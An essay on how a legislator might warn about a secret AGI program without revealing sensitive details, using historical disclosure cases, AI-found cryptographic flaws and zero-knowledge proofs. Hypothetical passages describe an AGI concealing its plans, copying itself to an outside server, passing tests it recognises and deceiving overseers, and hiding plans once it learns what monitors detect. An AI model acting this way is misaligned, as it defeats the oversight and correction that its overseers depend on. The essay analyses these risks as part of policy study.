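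Bitcoin holders sold without waiting for clarification. Bitcoin's signatures depend on a 256-bit elliptic curve, although no official had mentioned it. The price fell almost 14% on 3 December before recovering some of the loss (The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026)). By early on 5 December it was below $41,000, about half its level on 4 November (Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026)). It had lost almost a third of its value in four days, from a close near $59,600 on the day before the warning. But the figures also imply a steep fall in November, before the government had spoken, and traders were worried about interest rates. The warning probably caused a large part of the December drop, but it can't explain the whole slide since early November.

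On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the government had been referring to their findings. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. Bitcoin rose about 3% in three minutes and lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The companies still did not name an algorithm, so Valsorda's conclusion remains an inference.

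The companies also withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Someone who knew roughly when each model was ready could use those dates to estimate how capable a model has to be to find the flaw. The companies still gave rivals some help, because if two laboratories found weaknesses separately, a third with a similar model has a good chance of doing the same. If Valsorda is right, that laboratory also knows to examine 256-bit curves and to look for an attack that runs on ordinary computers. Bostrom would class this as an idea hazard.

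The officials were probably right to accept the risk of disclosure. People cannot replace weak encryption unless somebody tells them what to replace, and if openly available models catch up within months, as Schneier expects, secrecy would not have lasted long.

A legislator who gives protective advice about an AGI program would face a similar tradeoff. Suppose the system has learned to take over one model of industrial controller, and the legislator urges water companies to disconnect that model from the internet. Hackers would then know which controller to study. The legislator could hide the target by urging the companies to disconnect all remotely operated equipment, but many companies would do unnecessary work, and some would ignore such broad advice. If an existing recommendation from regulators protects the companies well enough, repeating it would reveal the least, because the legislator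 might have repeated it anyway.

### Ash from the Bravo test

In the encryption case the clue lay in the remedy. With the American hydrogen bomb, it lay in the harm itself.

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members became ill, and one died that September. American officials could not deny the fallout, but they kept the bomb's design secret.

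Japanese scientists analysed the ash, partly to help the doctors treating the crew. One of them, Yasushi Nishiwaki, shared the data with Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in London who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944. The ash contained uranium-237, which forms when a very fast neutron hits an atom of ordinary uranium-238 and knocks two neutrons out of it. Fission produces few neutrons that fast, so the uranium-237 pointed to hydrogen fusion, which produces many. Rotblat concluded that the bomb worked in three stages: a fission explosion set off fusion, and neutrons from the fusion then split a large mass of ordinary uranium. The last stage also explained why the bomb was so dirty, since splitting uranium produces most of the radioactive debris. He published his reasoning in 1955.

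Rotblat learned a central fact about the bomb from evidence about its victims. American officials could hardly have fully described the danger without revealing that fact, because the uranium was both the source of the fallout and part of the design. But Rotblat did not work out the whole design, and he could not tell from the ash how the first explosion compressed the fusion fuel, which was the hardest part of the problem.

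Some facts about an AGI program would both warn the public and help a rival. "A stolen copy could run on one office server" is an alarming statement about theft, but a rival could also infer from it that the system is small, so its makers must have relied on something other than size. "The system learned to conceal its plans because its trainers penalised it for writing them down" describes both a danger and a training method. In both cases the legislator can leave out the cause and say only that a stolen copy would be hard to find, or that the system conceals its plans. The warning is then less informative, because people understandably want to know why something is dangerous, and explaining why usually reveals the method.

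How much a clue reveals also depends on who gets hold of it. Rotblat had worked on the first bomb and understood what the uranium meant. Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that after an earlier American test, in 1952, he and a colleague gathered fresh snow to look for traces of it, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the sample down the drain.

### The missing sentence in the Smyth Report

The US government published its official account of the atomic bomb project on 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima. The Princeton physicist Henry Smyth, who wrote it, explained the physics and described the project's organisation but deliberately left out much of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering.

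In the first version, Smyth mentioned that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect had nearly prevented the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, from operating. Some fission products absorb neutrons, and a large enough buildup stops the chain reaction. At Hanford the main one was a form of xenon, and engineers overcame the effect by loading more fuel. A designer who knew this in advance could leave room for the extra fuel and avoid an expensive surprise.

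Princeton University Press published the account as a book a few weeks later without that sentence, but the Russian translation included it. Arnold Kramish, an American who studied the Soviet nuclear program, took this to mean that Soviet readers had compared the two versions. Removing a sentence from a long technical document draws the attention of anyone who compares versions to a detail they might otherwise have overlooked.

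The cut probably did little practical damage, because Soviet intelligence had other sources inside the American project and Soviet engineers would eventually have run into the effect themselves. But it also had no benefit, because copies of the first version were already circulating.

A legislator's warning is likely to exist in more versions than Smyth's did: a draft that colleagues have seen, the speech itself, a video of it and an official transcript. An AI model can compare them all in seconds, so if a sensitive sentence gets out by accident, leaving it alone is often safer than correcting the transcript.

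Published documents with black bars have a related weakness, because the width of a bar limits which words could be under it. If the hidden text is a company's name, and only five companies could have done the work, the width alone might identify it. A legislator who wants to release part of a document would usually do better to write a new summary, which has no gaps to measure.

### Georgy Flyorov and the quiet journals

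Outsiders can sometimes detect a secret program without seeing any document from it. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms occasionally split on their own. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and the American journals contained nothing about fission of any kind. The well-known researchers in the field had stopped publishing on it.

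American physicists had in fact agreed to hold back such papers, to avoid helping Germany. Flyorov, a junior officer, guessed from his reading in a library that the Americans were working on a bomb, which was one of the most closely guarded projects of the war. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build its own. His letter was not the only reason for the Soviet program, since Stalin's spies in Britain had already reported on the bomb.

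Flyorov could infer so much from the silence because an active field had suddenly gone quiet. His inference would be harder to repeat in AI, where the leading companies already keep many of their methods secret. A sudden change could still attract attention, for example if twenty prominent researchers left their jobs within a month and none announced a new one. A legislator can't prevent that, and a rival may have noticed it long before any warning.

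The legislator can more easily control what their own silences reveal. Suppose that after a general warning, reporters ask whether thieves have copied the system and whether it has attacked a foreign network, and the legislator says no to both. If the legislator then declines to say whether the system has deceived its testers, everyone will have a fairly good idea that it has. To avoid this, the legislator has to refuse from the start to answer any question about what went wrong, even when the answer is harmless. This will annoy reporters and may look evasive.

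### Four words about Egypt

In September 1975 a House committee led by Otis Pike was examining why American intelligence had failed to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in October 1973. The committee released parts of an intelligence summary from the time, in which analysts had dismissed Egypt's preparations as a routine exercise. Their list of those preparations included the words "and greater communications security".

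Intelligence officials objected to those four words. They argued that Egypt would now learn that the United States was monitoring its messages, because the United States could not otherwise know that Egypt was guarding them more carefully. President Gerald Ford demanded that the committee return the classified material it already had, and he withheld any more until the two sides reached a compromise.

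The words probably didn't do serious harm. Members of the committee pointed out that a published biography of Henry Kissinger had already described American interception in the same war, and Egypt's generals presumably assumed that somebody was listening. But the words didn't help the committee either, and Pike ended up in a fight over secrecy when he wanted one over incompetence. The committee's complaint was that analysts had seen the signs and misread them, and its list of signs was long enough without this one.

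The leak in this case revealed how the analysts knew something. A legislator could easily make the same mistake in a sentence about AGI that was meant to make a different point. "China's main laboratory abandoned its largest training run in March" might be an argument for slowing down, but if China never announced it, the sentence reveals a spy or an intercepted message. "The system was secretly planning to copy itself" reveals that the program's staff have some means of detecting hidden plans. If the system is misaligned and has access to the news, it might learn from that sentence that its overseers can see more than it had assumed, and hide its plans more carefully.

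### Checks before release

A legislator can look for most of these leaks in advance. It helps to begin by writing down exactly which facts have to stay secret, because people who have a vague sense that "the technical side" is sensitive tend to miss clues that come from elsewhere. Several checks need only a careful reader:

1. For each sentence, ask how anyone could know it. If the only plausible answer is a secret source or monitoring method, rewrite the sentence or cut it. This would have caught the four words about Egypt.
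2. Imagine that the secret fact were different, and draft the warning again for that case. Any passage that changes is a clue. If the NSA had done this with its list, it would have noticed whether its treatment of 2,048-bit RSA and P-256 made sense without a new attack.
3. Compare the final text with every earlier version that anyone outside the office has seen.
4. Agree in advance on which questions to refuse, and give the same instructions to everyone who might speak to reporters.
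5. Find out who else will act on the warning. A company that quietly replaces one piece of equipment the next morning may reveal more than the speech did.

The most demanding check is to have a separate team try to reconstruct what the legislator has withheld. The team's members need security clearances, because a correct guess would itself be classified, but they must not already know the answer. Before seeing the draft, they receive a list of ten ways the system might have been trained, only one of them true, and estimate the probability of each. They then read the draft and estimate again. If their average estimate for the true method rises from 10% to 15%, the draft reveals little. If it rises to 60%, the legislator can remove sentences one at a time to find which one caused the increase. AI models running on an isolated machine could repeat the exercise hundreds of times, as a rival's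 analysts might after the speech.

There are precedents for this kind of test. The rules for the Smyth Report allowed some facts to be published if a group of fifteen competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover them within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. Applying this rule took only a judgment, but in 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California tried something similar with real people. It asked young physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb using only public information. By 1967 they had produced a design that the laboratory considered credible.

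The Livermore physicists needed almost three years, and Valsorda an afternoon. If a team fails to find the secret in a week, that shows little more than that the draft doesn't give it away quickly. A rival can work for longer and combine the speech with other sources. A team checking American statements about Bravo could not have repeated Rotblat's reasoning without the ash from the *Lucky Dragon*. At least one member of the checking team should therefore know what the rival's spies have probably already collected.

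The team should also record its wrong guesses, because both the false and the true conclusions people drew from the encryption warning caused trouble. A legislator can rule out the most harmful wrong guesses in the text, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they said that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers. But each denial makes the remaining explanations more likely. If readers think four explanations are equally plausible and the legislator rules out one, each of the others goes from 25% to 33%, and two more denials leave only one.

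Finding a team may be the hardest part for a legislator acting against the wishes of the officials in charge. Most people with the right clearances and skills work for the executive branch, and some will feel obliged to report what they have read. A trusted committee aide with technical training is a poor replacement for a full team, but can run the first four checks in an evening.

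## Why should anyone believe a warning that withholds its evidence?

A warning is often hazardous because of the same details that make it believable. A legislator who removes every risky detail may be left with a claim like "the program is unsafe and Congress should stop it", which listeners cannot check. They would be much more convinced if they heard that the system copied itself to an outside server on 3 March through a flaw in a named piece of software, but hackers would also learn about the flaw.

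Listeners also have reasons to doubt the speaker. An alarming statement can bring a legislator attention and donations, embarrass a president from the other party, or help a bill pass. Even an honest legislator may exaggerate after a frightening briefing. Officials who know the facts often can't correct the exaggeration without revealing more secrets.

### Ron Wyden and the Patriot Act

On 26 May 2011 the Senate was about to grant a four-year extension of the Patriot Act, a surveillance law passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that when Americans found out how their government had secretly interpreted the law, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". He did not say what the interpretation was in his speech, which his office published as *Wyden Says Official Interpretations of Patriot Act Must be Made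 Public* (2011). He spent much of the speech on four earlier secret programs that had all caused an uproar when they became public.

Wyden and Senator Mark Udall had proposed an amendment requiring the attorney general to publish the government's interpretation of the law without describing any particular collection program. They withdrew it that day in return for a committee hearing and a possible later vote (Congressional Record's *Senate Colloquy on Secret Law* (2011)). The Senate then passed the extension by 72 votes to 23. In September the two senators were still disputing the Justice Department's claim that there was no secret law (Techdirt's *Senators Wyden & Udall To DOJ* (2011)). The interpretation stayed secret for two years after the speech.

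At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "not wittingly". In June the Guardian published a court order, leaked by Edward Snowden, that required Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. The government had decided that practically every American's phone records were relevant to terrorism investigations.

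Policy then changed fairly quickly. Clapper apologised for his answer. In January 2014 a federal privacy board concluded that the program lacked a sound legal basis and found no case in which the records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the Patriot Act did not authorise the program, and Congress voted to end the bulk collection a month later.

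The court order Snowden leaked probably mattered more than the fact it revealed. USA Today had reported in 2006, citing unnamed sources, that the NSA was collecting the phone records of tens of millions of Americans. Two of the phone companies denied taking part, and the program continued. Officials could not dismiss a court order in the same way. Wyden's warning was still useful because Clapper had answered his question falsely on the record, and that answer became evidence once the truth came out.

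It also gave him a reputation for credible warnings. In March 2026 Wyden warned of another secret interpretation, this time of Section 702, a law that lets the government collect foreigners' communications without a warrant and also picks up many Americans' messages. Schneier wrote in *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse* (2026) that "we have learned to take Wyden's warnings seriously". Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice told Mother Jones that Wyden "does not cry wolf" (*Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law*, 2026).

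Tom Cotton, the committee's Republican chairman, disagreed and accused Wyden on the Senate floor of a long-standing practice of "distorting highly classified material in public", according to The Intercept's *Ron Wyden Is Pissing Off the NSA’s Biggest Backers* (2026). Both men had access to the material, but the public had no way to tell which of them was right.

Wyden got further by using his vote to hold up a 45-day extension of Section 702 until Cotton and the committee's senior Democrat, Mark Warner, agreed to ask the administration to release, within 15 days, a separate secret court ruling on abuses of the law. The administration refused, according to Wyden's letter to colleagues (2026), and the ruling was still secret in late October (Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*). Section 702 has since lapsed, although EPIC, a privacy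 group suing for the ruling, says the surveillance continues under a court order. Wyden's warnings may have contributed to the lapse, but his allies could also cite published figures. The FBI had told Congress that its searches of Americans' data under the law rose 35% in 2025, to more than 7,000.

A legislator warning about a secret AGI program would probably lack Wyden's reputation and might not be able to wait two years for someone else to leak the evidence.

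### Mike Turner and the weapon in space

On 14 February 2024, Mike Turner, an Ohio Republican who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, announced that his committee had given all members of Congress access to information about a "serious national security threat". He asked President Biden to declassify the information, but did not name a country or a weapon.

The secret came out within hours, when ABC News and other outlets, citing unnamed sources, reported that Russia wanted to put a nuclear weapon in space to use against satellites. Reporters had many people to ask, because the committee had just invited more than 400 members of the House to read the file. The next day, White House spokesman John Kirby confirmed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon, but said that Russia had not deployed it and that nobody was in immediate danger.

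Several people thought Turner had caused needless alarm. The committee's senior Democrat, Jim Himes, called the matter significant but no cause for panic. White House officials had already scheduled a briefing for congressional leaders and wanted to begin with private diplomacy. Andy Ogles, a Republican congressman, asked for an investigation and suggested that Turner was trying to win votes for aid to Ukraine and for Section 702. Turner wanted to renew Section 702, and the House had been expected to vote on it that week.

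Turner replied that his committee had voted 23 to 1 to share the information with other members. He later said he had feared the administration was "sleepwalking" towards a disaster. The threat he warned about was real enough that the United States took it to the UN Security Council, where Russia in April vetoed a resolution against placing nuclear weapons in orbit.

People believed Turner mainly because the White House confirmed the story. A legislator who accuses the government of running a dangerous AGI program can't count on that, because the officials who could confirm the accusation would be the ones accused. Turner's vagueness also did little to protect the secret, and it left people guessing at his motives.

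### Signatures from both parties

A joint statement is more convincing when its signers have different reasons to lie. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that an AGI program is seriously dangerous. Suppose also that a member of the opposition would issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 45% of the time if it weren't, because embarrassing the president helps the opposition either way. The warning should raise the listener's estimate only to 33%.

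Now suppose a member of the president's own party also signs, someone who would sign 60% of the time if the danger were real but only 6% of the time if it weren't. The second signature raises the estimate to 83%. These figures are invented, but they show why one reluctant signer can be stronger evidence than several eager ones. A signature from someone who has publicly argued for building AGI quickly would be stronger still.

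The calculation treats the two judgments as independent, which overstates how much the second adds if both members heard the same briefing from the same officials. If the officials were wrong, both members may be wrong too. A reluctant colleague may also insist on weaker wording. Cotton and Warner agreed to request the release of a court ruling, but they did not jointly say what was in it, and the administration ignored their request.

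### Predictions that people can check

A legislator can also earn belief by predicting something the public can later see, such as "By June the administration will ask for another $20 billion for computing and will refuse to explain the request to most of Congress." If the prediction comes true, people have more reason to believe the rest of the warning. "Americans will be stunned" is a much worse prediction because it has no date and nobody can test it until the secret is out.

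However, the prediction may itself reveal a secret, and officials can make it false by changing their plans. It also has to come true early enough to be useful. If the program is three months from AGI, the legislator can't spend a year building a reputation for accuracy.

Cryptography lets a legislator commit to a statement now and reveal it later. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, which changes completely if even one comma changes. Nobody can practically work backwards from the fingerprint to the text. The legislator could write down what officials said, add a long random number to prevent anyone from guessing the text, and publish only the fingerprint. If the secret came out later, the legislator could release the text, and anyone could confirm that it matched the fingerprint.

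A published fingerprint would show that the legislator had written the text by a certain date, but not that the text was true. A dishonest legislator could publish fifty fingerprints and later reveal only the text that looked prophetic. The fingerprint would probably be most useful against officials who might later insist that nobody had warned them.

### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against building mirror life. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life mostly uses one form of each. Natural proteins, for example, are made of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

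The scientists argued that such a bacterium might go unrecognised by immune systems, which detect invaders largely by molecular shape. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it either. It could live on nutrients that have no handedness, and might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists thought building one was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try.

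The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria published a technical report of about 300 pages with their article, so other biologists could check each step against known science. They gave no recipe for a mirror bacterium, and nobody had one. Some signers also had something to lose. Kate Adamala, a lead author, had worked on making a mirror cell and gave up the project.

A warning about AGI could use the same approach for its general argument. Researchers without clearances can explain why a system that passes its tests may still be misaligned, as Kokotajlo did without using any classified facts. The legislator would then only need to add that such a system exists and that its overseers have no good answer to the argument.

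That last claim still depends on trust. The mirror life scientists were warning about something nobody had built, so they didn't need secret evidence that it existed. They also had years to persuade people. A legislator would be claiming that something dangerous is already happening where readers can't inspect it.

### A panel that sees everything

Outside experts can examine secret evidence and publish only their verdict. Cryptographers did something similar in November 2026. On the 16th, Anthropic gave several members of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) its unpublished results on lattice cryptography, a leading kind of post-quantum encryption. The group published its verdict two weeks later, the same day Anthropic released the papers.

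The most worrying result was a new quantum attack on some kinds of lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of two federal standards. The cryptographers expected somebody to improve the attack, but recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption. This gave readers a plain judgment from people who understood the mathematics. The NSA's encryption warning two days later left outsiders to interpret guidance that Shostack called "not very clear".

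The group had to take Anthropic's word that it had found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers. Experts can check an attack they are shown, but they can't easily confirm that a company has no others. The cryptographers therefore asked AI laboratories to disclose what they had tried, which systems had resisted, and how much effort they had put into each.

The same problem would arise if officials showed a panel three failed safety tests and hid a fourth. The panel would need to run its own tests, read the original records and interview staff alone. That is more access than evaluators inside AI companies usually get.

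Independence can be hard to demonstrate too. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the cryptographers' review group and then had to explain that it was not an Anthropic group. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reports that the group's website listed 21 members serving in a personal capacity but did not explain how the group chose its cases or whether it had any formal authority. Other cryptographers could at least check the group's reasoning because Anthropic published its papers, but nobody could do that for a panel on a classified program.

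For an AGI program, the legislator and the officials could each choose half the panel. They could also agree in advance on a few permitted verdicts, such as "the danger is as serious as the legislator says", "it is less serious", and "we did not get the access we needed". A verdict worded in advance would reveal very little about the technology. The executive branch controls most clearances and could refuse to grant them, but the public could then judge that refusal.

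### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. She wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that the colours differ without telling him which ball is red.

1. Ben holds one ball in each hand and shows them to Ana.
2. He puts his hands behind his back and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls.
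3. He shows them again, and Ana says whether he swapped them.
4. They repeat this 20 times.

If the balls were the same colour, Ana could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. Ben ends up almost certain that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

Modern versions replace the conversation with a small file that anyone can check. Someone runs a public computer program on secret data, and special software produces the file. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers and gets 5. The file proves that the program ran correctly, but a reader can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

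### Google's secret circuit

Google used such a proof in March 2026 to warn that quantum computers might break 256-bit elliptic curves sooner than people expected. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimated that one version of the attack needed at most 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) and 90 million Toffoli gates (resource-intensive basic operations). The paper withheld the circuit, meaning the exact sequence of operations. Babbush and Neven (2026) explained in a blog post, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, that they wanted to back up the estimate because an unsupported one could itself damage confidence in cryptocurrencies.

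The team proved its claim in four steps:

1. It published a fingerprint of the secret circuit, so that it could not switch to another circuit later.
2. It used the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 test problems, which stopped it from picking problems the circuit happened to get right.
3. A public program simulated the circuit on every problem, checked the answers, and counted the qubits and gates.
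4. Special software produced a file proving that the program had run and that the circuit had passed.

If the circuit gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be at most 0.99^9024, or about 1 in 2^130. Occasional errors don't matter, because an attacker whose attempt fails can run the circuit again.

The proof covers one step of the attack, adding two points on the curve, and shows that this step takes at most 2.7 million Toffoli gates. The full attack repeats the step 28 times, with about 200,000 extra gates each time, for a total of roughly 81 million gates, within the claimed 90 million. The more alarming estimates, that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a key in about nine minutes, also depend on assumptions about future hardware that the proof does not cover.

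In April a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits found bugs in Google's checking program and used them to forge a valid-looking proof of a better result, a circuit with no Toffoli gates. One trick used invalid instruction codes that performed the operation without being counted. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims still stood. But anyone who relied on the proof had been trusting both the mathematics and Google's programmers to have written the checking program correctly.

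The secret lasted about two months. André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, read the Google team's earlier papers and published circuits that needed similar resources. Craig Gidney, one of the Google researchers, had expected something like this. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, gives three reasons why such proofs protect secrets poorly: announcing a hidden solution draws people to the problem, knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, and violent people learn from the proof whom to threaten. He now thinks researchers should publish openly.

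Gidney's objections would apply to many proofs about what an AGI can do. A rival that receives mathematical proof of a new ability has a better reason to pursue it than one that hears a rumour from a politician.

### What could someone prove about an AGI program?

A zero-knowledge proof can establish the result of a computation on secret data without revealing the data. Some useful claims about an AGI program can be proved this way, but the most important accusations cannot.

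| Claim | Could a zero-knowledge proof establish it? |
|---|---|
| The model scored 95% on a published hacking test | Yes, if an ordinary program can mark the answers |
| The model gave false answers to 200 of 1,000 factual questions | Yes, but not why it did so |
| An official's memo contains a certain sentence | Yes, if the memo has a digital signature that outsiders can verify |
| The model is misaligned | No |
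| Officials intend to use it to seize power | No |
| Officials covered up a failed test | No, although a proof could support part of the case |

The legislator would need the program's staff to help produce the first two proofs, because somebody has to run the software on the model weights. A dishonest manager could give the staff a weaker model. A fingerprint shows that every test used the same model, but not that the program actually relies on that model. Proofs about large models also take a lot of computation. In 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo reported proving a single run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, and an AGI might be far larger and need thousands of runs.

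Misalignment is harder to prove because it concerns what a system would do in situations that nobody has tested. Google's 9,024 tests were informative because they came from the same range of problems that the circuit would face in use, and because a 1% error rate was acceptable. An AGI could answer 9,024 questions honestly because it recognised them as a test, then deceive its overseers when it had a real opportunity, and one such failure might cause a disaster.

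Proving a cover-up also involves showing what people knew and why they acted. A signed memo might prove that on 4 May an official received a report of a failed test, and a public transcript might show the same official denying any failure six days later. Someone would still have to ask whether the official read the report, and whether the report and the denial concerned the same test. An inspector general or a congressional committee can put those questions to witnesses under oath.

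## When is it better to wait, and for how long?

A legislator who takes the time to get sworn testimony and expert review may end up with a stronger warning, or find that no warning is needed. Nobody can take back a disclosure, but a legislator who stays silent this month can still speak next month.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this problem in land use. Once a developer has built on a wilderness, nobody can restore it, and people may later learn that it was worth more than they thought. A planner who ignores the chance to learn will therefore build too readily. Economists call the extra value of waiting "quasi-option value". The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists three conditions for it: the action is irreversible, its results are uncertain, and delay brings new information. The third condition may not hold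 for a legislator if officials have stopped answering questions.

Staying silent can also have irreversible consequences. If humans lose control of an AGI, or a small group uses one to take over the state, a warning the following month can't undo it. The legislator therefore has to weigh what they would learn by waiting against the harm the delay might allow.

### A worked example

Suppose that disclosure is worth +10 if the program is dangerous and −8 if it is not, compared with silence, and that the legislator thinks both equally likely. The numbers are invented. Speaking now is worth

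0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = +1

Now suppose that waiting a month would reveal the truth, but that a warning would lose a share d of its benefit in the meantime. The legislator would then speak only if the program turned out to be dangerous, so waiting is worth

0.5 × 10(1 − d) = 5(1 − d)

If d is 20%, waiting is worth 4. Waiting wins unless d exceeds 80%, because it removes the risk of a damaging false alarm.

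A month of questions will rarely settle the matter, though. If the legislator reaches the right answer with probability r, whether or not the program is dangerous, and speaks only when the answer is "dangerous", waiting is worth

5r(1 − d) − 4(1 − r)

| Chance of reaching the right answer | Value of waiting if d is 20% | Waiting beats speaking now if d is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 | 80% |
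| 90% | 3.2 | 69% |
| 80% | 2.4 | 55% |
| 70% | 1.6 | 37% |
| 60% | 0.8 | 13% |

Below about 56%, the new evidence is too weak to change the decision, so there is no reason to wait for it.

The result also depends on the stakes. If silence about a dangerous program could lead to permanent disaster, the benefit of warning might be +100 instead of +10. Speaking now is then worth 46, and waiting for a certain answer is better only if d is below 8%. Waiting for an answer that is 80% reliable has no benefit, because even a reassuring answer would leave a 20% chance of danger, and speaking would still be worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 8, or +13.6. But a disclosure might also do permanent harm, for example by starting a race. If that changes the −8 to −80, the original limits return.

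Someone who is already fairly sure has less to learn by waiting. With the original payoffs and an 80% chance of danger, speaking now is worth 6.4, and waiting for certainty is better only if d is below 20%.

Each extra month of waiting usually yields less new information than the one before. Suppose a warning loses 15% of its remaining benefit every month, while the legislator's reliability rises from 80% after one month to 88% after two and 91% after three. Waiting one month is then worth 2.6, waiting two is worth 2.7 and waiting three is worth 2.4, so the legislator should decide after two months.

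All this assumes that the legislator uses the time well, for instance by asking staff to repeat a failed test or getting a cleared outsider to read the original records. The legislator would learn much less by asking the program's managers whether everything was all right, because they would probably say yes whether or not it was.

### Project Zero's 90 days

Security researchers face a similar choice when they find a flaw in someone else's software. If they publish immediately, attackers may exploit the flaw before the developer fixes it, but if they let the developer choose the publication date, the developer may never fix it.

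Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in many companies' products, sets developers a deadline. Its researchers had let developers decide the timing for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws went unfixed, according to Google Project Zero (2019). The team also had growing evidence that attackers were finding many of the same flaws, so keeping them secret did not keep users safe.

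Developers now get 90 days to fix a flaw. If they release a fix in time, the team gives users another 30 days to install it before publishing the details. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline, or up to 14 days later if a fix is nearly ready. For flaws attackers are already using, the deadline is seven days. By July 2025 the team had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws without a fix. It had made ten exceptions, including one that allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in computer processors.

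In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing early that it had found a flaw. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the developer's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but withholds technical details to avoid helping attackers. Willis (2025), announcing the trial, explained that a fix often stalls between the company that makes a component and the companies that build it into their products. With early notice, those companies know to expect a fix.

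Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the added pressure on developers but thought that a notice that doesn't indicate severity could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products.

The trial was still running on 3 November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six flaws that had passed their deadline without a fix. Five were in Google's own Android software or Pixel phones, and the oldest had gone unfixed for more than seven months. A public deadline puts pressure on developers, but it can't force them to fix a flaw, even at the company that set the deadline.

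A legislator could fairly easily copy the private part of this policy by telling officials at the start what has to change and by when. Copying the early public notice would be riskier. Everybody knows that software has flaws, so announcing one more reveals little. But if a member of the intelligence committee announced that they had given officials 60 days to fix something, national security reporters would try to find out what it was, as they did after Mike Turner's announcement in 2024.

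### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was a proposed method for signing digital documents, designed to resist quantum computers, and had reached the third round of a NIST competition. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found a better attack in about 60 hours. The attack cut the expected work of breaking a small practice version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The full-size versions remained impractical to break.

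Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026 and published it on 28 July, roughly one to two months later. The designers helped verify it. They withdrew HAWK the day after publication because the obvious remedies, such as doubling its parameters, would have made it uncompetitive, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the delay put no users at risk.

Meanwhile, other people were getting close. On 25 June another team posted what it thought might be a much faster attack. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes using AI models to test it and finding that one of its assumptions failed. Two cryptographers in the Netherlands had already worked out most of the approach that Anthropic's model completed, and one of them later thought that only a modest step had been missing. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method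 of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that a human reached similar results later in the week of publication, though the published attack may have helped.

If Anthropic had waited another six months, somebody else would probably have found the weakness. A legislator can't assume that a secret will stay secret during a long wait either. A leak from someone less careful might include the technical details the legislator meant to withhold.

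### Where the comparison with software fails

A misaligned AGI is harder to repair reliably than a software flaw, and the repair is harder to check. Developers might train away the behaviour that testers noticed but leave the underlying aim in place, so a legislator who accepts a quick fix at the deadline may be accepting a problem that has only become harder to detect.

The program's managers may not want to fix the problem. A software company that ignores a serious flaw can lose customers, and most developers agree with Project Zero about what counts as a flaw. But officials racing to build AGI may see what most worries the legislator, such as the system's growing role in its own development, as the purpose of the program. They could also use the 90 days to finish the system or cut off the legislator's briefings.

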